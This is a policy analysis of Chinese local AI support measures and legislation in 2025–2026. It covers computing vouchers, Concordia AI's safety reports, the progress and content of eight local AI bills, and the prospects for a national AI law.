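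Guangdong's newest policy is an action plan that the provincial government's general office issued in spring 2026. It lists 63 uses of AI in seven areas, from scientific research to traditional industries, and promises more support for computing power, data and talent, according to HKTDC's *Guangdong Unveils Action Plan for AI-Powered Development Across All Scenarios*. Internet Info Agency (2026) describes the plan's support for self-driving technology, which builds on the car industries of Guangzhou and Shenzhen.

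### What a computing voucher is worth

Baiyun, a district of Guangzhou, announced computing vouchers on 1 April 2026. Baiyun District's *Baiyun unveils new policy to support AI industry* (2026) sets out the terms in English. Companies qualify if they spend more than 1 million yuan a year on AI computing power to train large models, develop AI agents or label data. The voucher covers 10 per cent of the cost, or 15 per cent for one-person companies and other small AI startups. The annual limit is 10 million yuan.

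A company that spends 3 million yuan a year receives 300,000 yuan, or 450,000 if it counts as a small startup. This helps, but it's unlikely to determine whether the company trains a model.

The English announcement leaves two points open, and both affect what companies get:

- **The limit.** If it applies to each company, it hardly matters, because a company would need a bill of 100 million yuan to reach it at the 10 per cent rate. If it applies to the whole scheme, 33 companies with bills of 3 million yuan would use up almost all the money.
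- **The threshold.** A startup that spends 800,000 yuan gets 120,000 if the minimum of 1 million yuan doesn't apply to small firms, and nothing if it does.

An applicant would need the Chinese text or a call to the district office to settle either point.

Other places are more generous, at least on paper. Beijing's sub-centre, the new administrative district in the east of the capital, published draft measures in October 2025 offering vouchers of up to 30 per cent, capped at 500,000 yuan per company. The table shows the most a company with a computing bill of 3 million yuan could receive under each policy.

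| Policy | Maximum share | Most the company could receive (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, 2023 | 10% | 300,000 |
| Baiyun, 2026 | 10%, or 15% for small startups | 300,000 or 450,000 |
| Beijing sub-centre, 2025 draft | 30% | 500,000, because of the limit |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 30% from the city | 900,000 |
| Zhongguancun Science City, 2025 draft | 50%, for Chinese computing power | 1,500,000 |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 100% from city and district together | 3,000,000 |

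Several of these places also offer money to companies that complete the filing required by central regulation. The Beijing sub-centre's draft offers up to 1 million yuan to a company whose generative AI service has completed filing with the CAC and is in successful use. Guangzhou's draft offers up to 1.5 million yuan to companies whose filed models have at least five commercial uses and more than 10 million yuan in contracts. Local promotion of AI can therefore strengthen a central rule, because companies that skip filing don't qualify for the money.

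### Central doubts about local spending

The case against these subsidies is that too many places are paying for the same thing. Experts in 环球网's *人工智能产业布局提速* (2023) were already warning local governments against rushing into AI and duplicating each other's projects. The same article reports that Shenzhen alone was planning a group of AI funds worth 100 billion yuan.

Xi Jinping took up the criticism at a central conference on cities in July 2025, asking whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. The People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, published the remarks on 17 July. Shanghai issued its 1 billion yuan of vouchers 11 days later, the Beijing sub-centre proposed its own in October, and Baiyun followed in spring 2026.

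Xi's question makes most sense as a warning to provinces with little AI industry, and Shanghai has one of the largest, so it would be too strong to call this spending defiance. The central government was also encouraging it. Shanghai's measures point companies towards a national computing voucher, and the sub-centre's draft cites the State Council's "AI+" policy as a basis. Baiyun is a better example of the problem, because it is a district of a city that had already drafted its own voucher scheme.

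Local and central policy differ less on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Baiyun began subsidising their development with vouchers on 1 April 2026. Three days later TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, listed agent safety among its priorities for the year, *AI Safety in China #26* reports. TC260 has also published a 90-page study of the risks from agents, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The two efforts are compatible, but Baiyun's announcement includes no safety condition for the vouchers.

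### Using Concordia AI's reports

Few outsiders have time to read every local policy in Chinese, so many will start with an analyst's summary. For AI safety, the obvious choice is Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China* series.

The May 2024 edition of Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* is now mainly of historical interest. It found that Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Anhui had issued policies on AGI or large models, and that Zhejiang and Fujian had issued broader AI development policies. It compared the policies on seven kinds of safety measure. It concluded that the three main hubs, Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, mostly wanted to speed up development, but had also included provisions on topics such as international cooperation, ethics and testing.

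Shanghai's 2023 text supports that summary, though some of the provisions are thin. Here is how it does on all seven measures:

| Concordia AI's category | What Shanghai's 2023 measures contain |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Nothing |
| Early warning of risks | Nothing |
| International cooperation | Encouragement for the Lingang zone to explore exchanges on large models (item 8) |
| Supervision before release | Help with the safety assessment and filing that national rules already require (item 10) |
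| Ethics | One of the subjects the testing centre covers (item 2) |
| Safety or security testing | The testing centre (item 2) |
| Watermarking and provenance | Nothing |

The international item comes in a paragraph about attracting companies and skilled workers. It counts as international cooperation, but nothing in it is specifically about safety. A reader who saw only the category could easily imagine something closer to joint work on dangerous models.

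The term 安全 causes similar trouble because it can mean "safety", "security" or both, and CSET leaves the choice to the translator. When Shanghai plans to test models for 安全, the tests could check whether a model gives dangerous advice, whether hackers can break into it, or whether it produces content that the authorities forbid. Content checks are quite likely to be a large part of the testing, since Concordia AI found that the 2024 national standard on generative AI security dealt mostly with training data and content. That standard mentions long-term risks such as deception and self-replication but has no concrete measures against them. Concordia AI translates the term as "safety/security" where the meaning is unclear, which is a good practice to follow.

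The reports are also narrower than their title suggests. The 2024 edition concentrates on risks from the most advanced models and from specialised systems in dangerous fields such as biology. It leaves out data security, protecting model weights from theft, and military AI. This scope makes sense for a report on frontier safety, but it excludes much of what local governments do, including nearly all the subsidies above.

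The 2024 edition also predates Shanghai's vouchers and the current plans of Beijing and Guangdong. Concordia AI announced a new edition, with an interactive companion website, in its *AI Safety in China* newsletter on 14 July 2026. Anyone using the new edition for local policy should check which provinces it covers and compare its dates with the latest notices on government websites. The newsletter comes out more often, with two briefs each in September and October 2026, but the headlines of all four were about national or international matters.

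Concordia AI has some reason to emphasise signs that Chinese officials care about safety, because it also works in the field it describes. It runs a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models, and it held a safety forum at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai. Its chief executive handed out the first report at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, and the organisation has proposed ways for other countries to work with China on AI governance. However, the 2024 report doesn't read like advocacy. It states plainly that national leaders showed little focus on frontier safety and that local policies were mainly about development.

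## The local AI bills of 2026 and the national AI law

In 2026, the provinces of Guangdong and Jiangsu and the cities of Guangzhou, Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi, Hangzhou and Xiamen worked on their own AI laws. Unlike the large-model policies, these laws can bind companies once they take effect.

### Where each bill stands

The table shows the latest known stage of each bill as of early December 2026. The most recent source for the Wuxi, Hangzhou and Guangdong bills is 瞭望's survey of 17 October, so they may have progressed since then.

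| Place | Latest stage |
|---|---|
| Suzhou | In force since 1 December |
| Guangzhou | Reported as passed, after a third reading planned for October |
| Jiangsu | Second reading held; the full provincial congress votes in early 2027 |
| Xiamen | First reading on 26 August; before the legislature again in October |
| Nanjing | First reading on 29–30 June; second reading unconfirmed |
| Wuxi | First reading held by mid-October |
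| Hangzhou | Public comment from 27 July to 27 August; first reading still to come in mid-October |
| Guangdong | Public comment in September; first reading still to come in mid-October |

Jiangsu narrowly kept to its timetable. On 30 November its standing committee heard the report on the bill's review, according to *省十四届人大常委会第二十六次会议开幕* (2026) in Xinhua Daily, the provincial Party newspaper. Two days later the committee voted to send the bill to the full congress, according to the Yangtse Evening Post's *江苏省十四届人大常委会第二十六次会议闭幕* (2026). Standing committees can pass most local regulations themselves, but the Legislation Law reserves especially important local matters for the full congress. Jiangsu's leaders apparently put AI in that category.

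The status of Guangzhou's regulation is less certain. 新浪科技 reports in its survey that the city has passed it, but that is one secondary report, so anyone citing the regulation as law should find the official announcement first. Guangdong's standing committee also has to approve the text before it can take effect.

An outsider can easily miss a step in a local bill's progress, and this may have happened with Nanjing's AI bill. The same Jiangsu session had 18 city regulations to approve. It approved those from "Nanjing and other cities," but the press did not name the regulations. The AI bill could be among them, though it would have had to go through the remaining steps quickly, because it had not yet had its second reading in mid-October.

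### What the bills share

Most of the safety duties in the bills come from existing central rules. 瞭望 lists model safety assessment, ethics review, algorithm filing and content labelling as common elements, and describes the bills as bringing together requirements that central departments had already issued. Filing and safety assessment come from the CAC's rules on algorithms and generative AI, labelling from the 2025 measures, and ethics review from central departments' trial rule on AI ethics review and services.

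The Jiangsu, Wuxi and Hangzhou bills also require providers of generative AI to prevent illegal output, review content and prepare for emergencies. The CAC's Interim Measures already cover most of this, so a company that complies with the central rules should have little extra to do.

Repeating a central duty can still have some effect. It gives a named city department the job of applying the rule, and it lets the local congress inspect how well officials do so, as Shenzhen's congress did with its own law. Guangzhou's draft also provides for a centre to help companies with filing and testing, according to the Yangcheng Evening News's *广州拟为人工智能立法* (2026).

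The bills also share graded supervision, which they take largely from Shenzhen and Shanghai, but they put more weight on how people use a system when setting its risk level. Hangzhou's officials also want to adjust the levels as the technology changes.

Most of the text is about promotion. Jiangsu's industry chief told legislators that companies found computing power too expensive, data hard to get and skilled people hard to keep, as Xinhua Daily's *“词元”首次写入江苏省地方性法规* (2026) reports. The bills respond with public computing services, data sets and lists of wanted AI uses. Several also support two newer business ideas:

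- **Tokens (词元).** These are the small units of text or other data that a model processes, and providers often charge by them. Guangdong and Hangzhou have clauses on a "token economy", and Jiangsu would explore trading in tokens.
- **One-person companies (一人公司).** One founder uses AI to do the work of a team. Suzhou's regulation covers them in Article 19, which Xinhua Daily's *江苏首部人工智能专项地方性法规出台* (2026) calls a national first for a local regulation.

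In a more unusual proposal, Xiamen's industry department would send "AI commissioners" (人工智能特派员) to government offices and industrial parks to help them find uses for AI, according to Xiamen Daily's *厦门人工智能产业促进条例草案提交一审* (2026).

### The new duties

Jiangsu's bill would require AI service providers to explain algorithmic decisions in easily understood terms when an affected person asks. This requirement would apply in important fields such as public administration, health care, finance and the courts, where a decision may affect personal rights or the public interest.

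Jiangsu's clause goes somewhat beyond existing law. Suppose a bank in Nanjing uses another company's scoring model to refuse a loan. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, the applicant can already ask the bank to explain an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights. Jiangsu's clause sets a lower threshold, requiring only that the decision "may affect" those rights. If "AI service provider" means the company behind the model, the applicant may also be able to ask that company for an explanation. If it means the bank, the clause adds rather little.

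Under Hangzhou's draft, providers would assess whether their algorithms are fair and explainable. They would also tell users about the algorithms' shortcomings and, in general terms, how they work.

Both Nanjing and Hangzhou would have their labour departments monitor AI's effects on employment. Hangzhou's draft goes further and calls for preventing "malicious layoffs" (恶意裁员) in the name of AI, and the use of AI as an excuse to avoid duties to workers. It also requires training and re-employment policies for people whose jobs are at risk. Dong Yulan, who heads the AI division at the city's planning agency, told 瞭望 that the aim was to signal that technical progress must not come at workers' expense. The layoff clause does seem to be mainly a signal. As reported, it doesn't define a malicious layoff or give workers a new claim, so a dismissed employee would probably still rely on national labour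 law.

Hangzhou's clause on public decisions looks more useful. The city would have to publish the basic logic and main parameters of any algorithm that helps officials make a decision, and keep records of the whole process so that others can review the result. A resident who lost a school place or a housing subsidy could then at least find out what the algorithm took into account. The clause's value will depend largely on whether the final text makes exceptions for security or trade secrets.

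Nanjing and Hangzhou would both allow limited trials of innovative products whose risks are uncertain. Shenzhen's 2022 law allows trials only for low-risk products, which leaves out many of the products officials would learn most from testing. The newer clauses could cover them, but that makes it more important how many people a trial may involve, how long it may last and who can stop it.

Guangzhou's draft has a list of prohibitions. The Yangcheng Evening News quotes two of them:

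- **False information.** People who research or use AI may not cause it to generate false information. Read literally, this would put every chatbot developer in breach, since all chatbots make mistakes. Legislators presumably mean deliberate misuse, but the quoted wording doesn't include intent.
- **Missing safeguards.** They may not operate AI where lives or property are at stake, as in self-driving cars or medical support systems, without an effective "safety intervention mechanism" (安全干预机制). This probably means a way for a person to take over or stop the system.

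The second is one of the more concrete safety duties in the eight texts. If a new AI product has no clear rules for entering the market, the draft also bars officials from simply banning it or leaving it unsupervised.

### Following the Guangzhou bill

Records of a bill appear in several places, and the Chinese terms change with each stage. The terms to search for in Guangzhou's case are listed below.

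| Stage | Where to look | Search terms |
|---|---|---|
| Annual plan | City standing committee's website | 广州市人大常委会 立法工作计划 |
| Government draft | Websites of the drafting department and the justice bureau | 人工智能 条例 送审稿 / 征求意见稿 |
| Readings | Agendas and reports of standing committee sessions; city newspapers | 人工智能 条例草案 审议 |
| Revised draft | City standing committee's website | 草案修改稿 征求意见稿 |
| Vote | Report on the last day of the session | 表决通过 人工智能 条例 |
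| Provincial approval | Guangdong standing committee's website | 批准 广州市人工智能发展促进条例 |
| Final text | Standing committee's announcement; National Database of Laws and Regulations (国家法律法规数据库) | 广州市人工智能发展促进条例 公告 施行 |

The city's standing committee published its revised draft on 17 August and took comments until 18 September. Guangzhou Daily's *广州拟立法促进人工智能发展* (2026) reported it the same day and included the planned month of the vote, a postal address, an email address and a link to the comment form. The Yangcheng Evening News published its article a day later. The two articles overlap heavily, but only the second quotes the draft's prohibitions, so reading more than one local paper is worthwhile.

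After a vote, the next useful event is often a press conference. Guangzhou held one on 20 October, 12 days before its regulation on attracting skilled workers to Nansha district took effect. 莫 (2026), in *《广州市南沙人才发展促进条例》11月1日起施行*, reports that legislators and four city and district bodies explained the clauses and how they would carry them out. A similar press conference for the AI regulation would be a good source on who will enforce it.

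Suzhou's AI regulation gives a rough idea of the timing. The city's standing committee passed it on 1 September, the province approved it on 30 September, and it took effect two months later.

Other places publish in a different order. Hangzhou's justice bureau put its draft out for comment before the standing committee had seen it, while Xiamen's standing committee asked for comments about six weeks before the first reading. The law firm Merits & Tree links to both official notices in its monthly digest, *人工智能月刊* (2026). The firm says AI generated part of the issue, so the digest is better for finding notices than for quoting them.

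Several things can mislead a reader who relies on the press:

- **Headlines run ahead of the law.** In July, Xinhua Daily announced that tokens had entered a Jiangsu regulation for the first time. The bill had only had its first reading.
- **National surveys run behind it.** 瞭望 still placed Suzhou's bill between its first and second readings on 17 October, more than two weeks after the province had approved it.
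- **AI clauses turn up in other bills.** A Jiangsu bill on unfair competition would forbid businesses to use AI-generated material for false advertising or to disparage competitors. A legislative committee wants to treat unlabelled AI advertising as false or misleading, according to the Yangtse Evening Post's *江苏拟立法加强反不正当竞争* (2026). A search for titles containing 人工智能 would miss this, although it could give the central labelling rule more force than many AI bills do.

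### Comparing two drafts

It helps to save each draft when it appears, because comment pages may not stay online. Matching articles between drafts by subject is more reliable than matching them by number, since one new article changes all the numbers after it. A text comparison tool will find the changes, but most will be stylistic. The important ones are changes to the verbs (such as 应当, "shall", becoming 鼓励, "encourage"), to who has the duty, and to any exceptions or penalties.

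A comparison of Guangzhou's August draft with the final text could start with the clause on false information, where the draft uses 导致 (cause). If the final text instead forbids people to use AI to make false information, the main target shifts from developers whose models make mistakes to users who spread lies. If it adds 故意 (deliberately), the clause no longer covers honest mistakes. An English summary could easily use the same sentence for all three versions.

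The most useful accompanying documents for understanding changes to a bill are the drafting explanation (起草说明) and the report on the results of the review (审议结果的报告). Press reports also show which proposals to look for in the next draft. Jiangsu's finance and economic committee, for example, asked for a separate clause on AI in government services. Nanjing Daily's *南京立法护航AI“一人公司”创新创业* (2026) reports that a Nanjing congress deputy from a local manufacturer wanted a city ethics committee to review major public projects before they start. If either proposal appears in a later text, its source is fairly clear.

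### Do local trials foreshadow national law?

China has often tried policies locally before adopting them nationally. In the usual account, the central government lets a few places experiment, watches the results, and extends what works "from point to surface" (由点到面). Household farming spread this way from provinces such as Anhui around 1980. But trials can stall. Shanghai and Chongqing began taxing some homes in 2011, and more than a decade later there was still no national tax on homes.

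In the 2024 talk *AI Policy in China*, Ng of Concordia AI argues that, because of this long tradition, local policies on large models "could be some indication of forthcoming national level policies". Ng also reports a speech in which a senior official of the National People's Congress seemed to prefer local trials and flexible use of existing rules to an immediate national law, and the eight bills fit that preference well.

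The record so far gives less support to the prediction. The central rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, months before Shenzhen or Shanghai passed a law. The CAC published its draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, before Beijing announced its large-model measures. The central rule on AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026, before any of the eight bills had passed, and 瞭望 names it as part of the framework local legislators were working within.

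Even graded supervision, the strongest candidate for a local invention, is a doubtful example because the 2022 algorithm rules already required the CAC to sort algorithm providers by type and level. The central government also first recommended lists of wanted AI uses, and Shenzhen then made them mandatory.

The provinces have mostly taken their binding duties from central regulation. There is better evidence that local governments copy each other. Jiangsu's drafters had no national AI law to work from and borrowed from Shanghai and Shenzhen when they defined the AI industry.

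The claim is most interesting for the comprehensive AI law, which China has yet to pass, so the matter isn't settled. Legal scholar Wen Yuheng told 瞭望 that the similar solutions in the bills could inform national safety legislation. That is plausible for administrative tools such as limited trials, explanations on request and records of AI-assisted decisions. National drafters could adopt these with little change, and some cities may have used them by then.

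Local bills are much less plausible as tests for the largest questions. The people 瞭望 interviewed want national law to settle responsibility for AI, citizens' rights, governance across regions and international rules. On liability, they want the law to deny AI legal personality, hold people responsible for it, and divide that responsibility among service providers, deployers and users. They also want national rules on intellectual property in training data and AI output. Cities can't test most of this because it lies outside their legislative powers, so the local bills give little indication of who will pay when an AI system injures somebody.

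### The national AI law

The government announced plans for a national AI law in June 2023. Scholars then wrote unofficial drafts, including one led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and another by Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law. According to Ng, both contain provisions relevant to the safety of the most advanced models, with special requirements for systems above a certain size and exemptions for open-source AI. Zhang, whose drafting experience gives her view some weight, was among the experts who told 瞭望 that the local bills were scouting the way for national legislation.

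Progress then seemed to slow, and the official's remarks about local trials date from this period. But on 30 July 2026 the Politburo called for a better system of AI governance, and the next day a spokesperson for the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, promised to speed up the AI law, according to Merits & Tree. In mid-October, 瞭望 also described national work as accelerating, but China still had no comprehensive AI law.

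The planning agency can promise to move quickly on the AI law, but the legislature decides when to pass it. The clearest sign of progress would be an AI bill on the agenda of the National People's Congress standing committee, which is usually followed by a draft for comment on the congress's website. It is best to search for both 人工智能法 (AI law) and 人工智能健康发展 (healthy development of AI), because 瞭望 uses the second phrase for the planned legislation and the final title may contain either.
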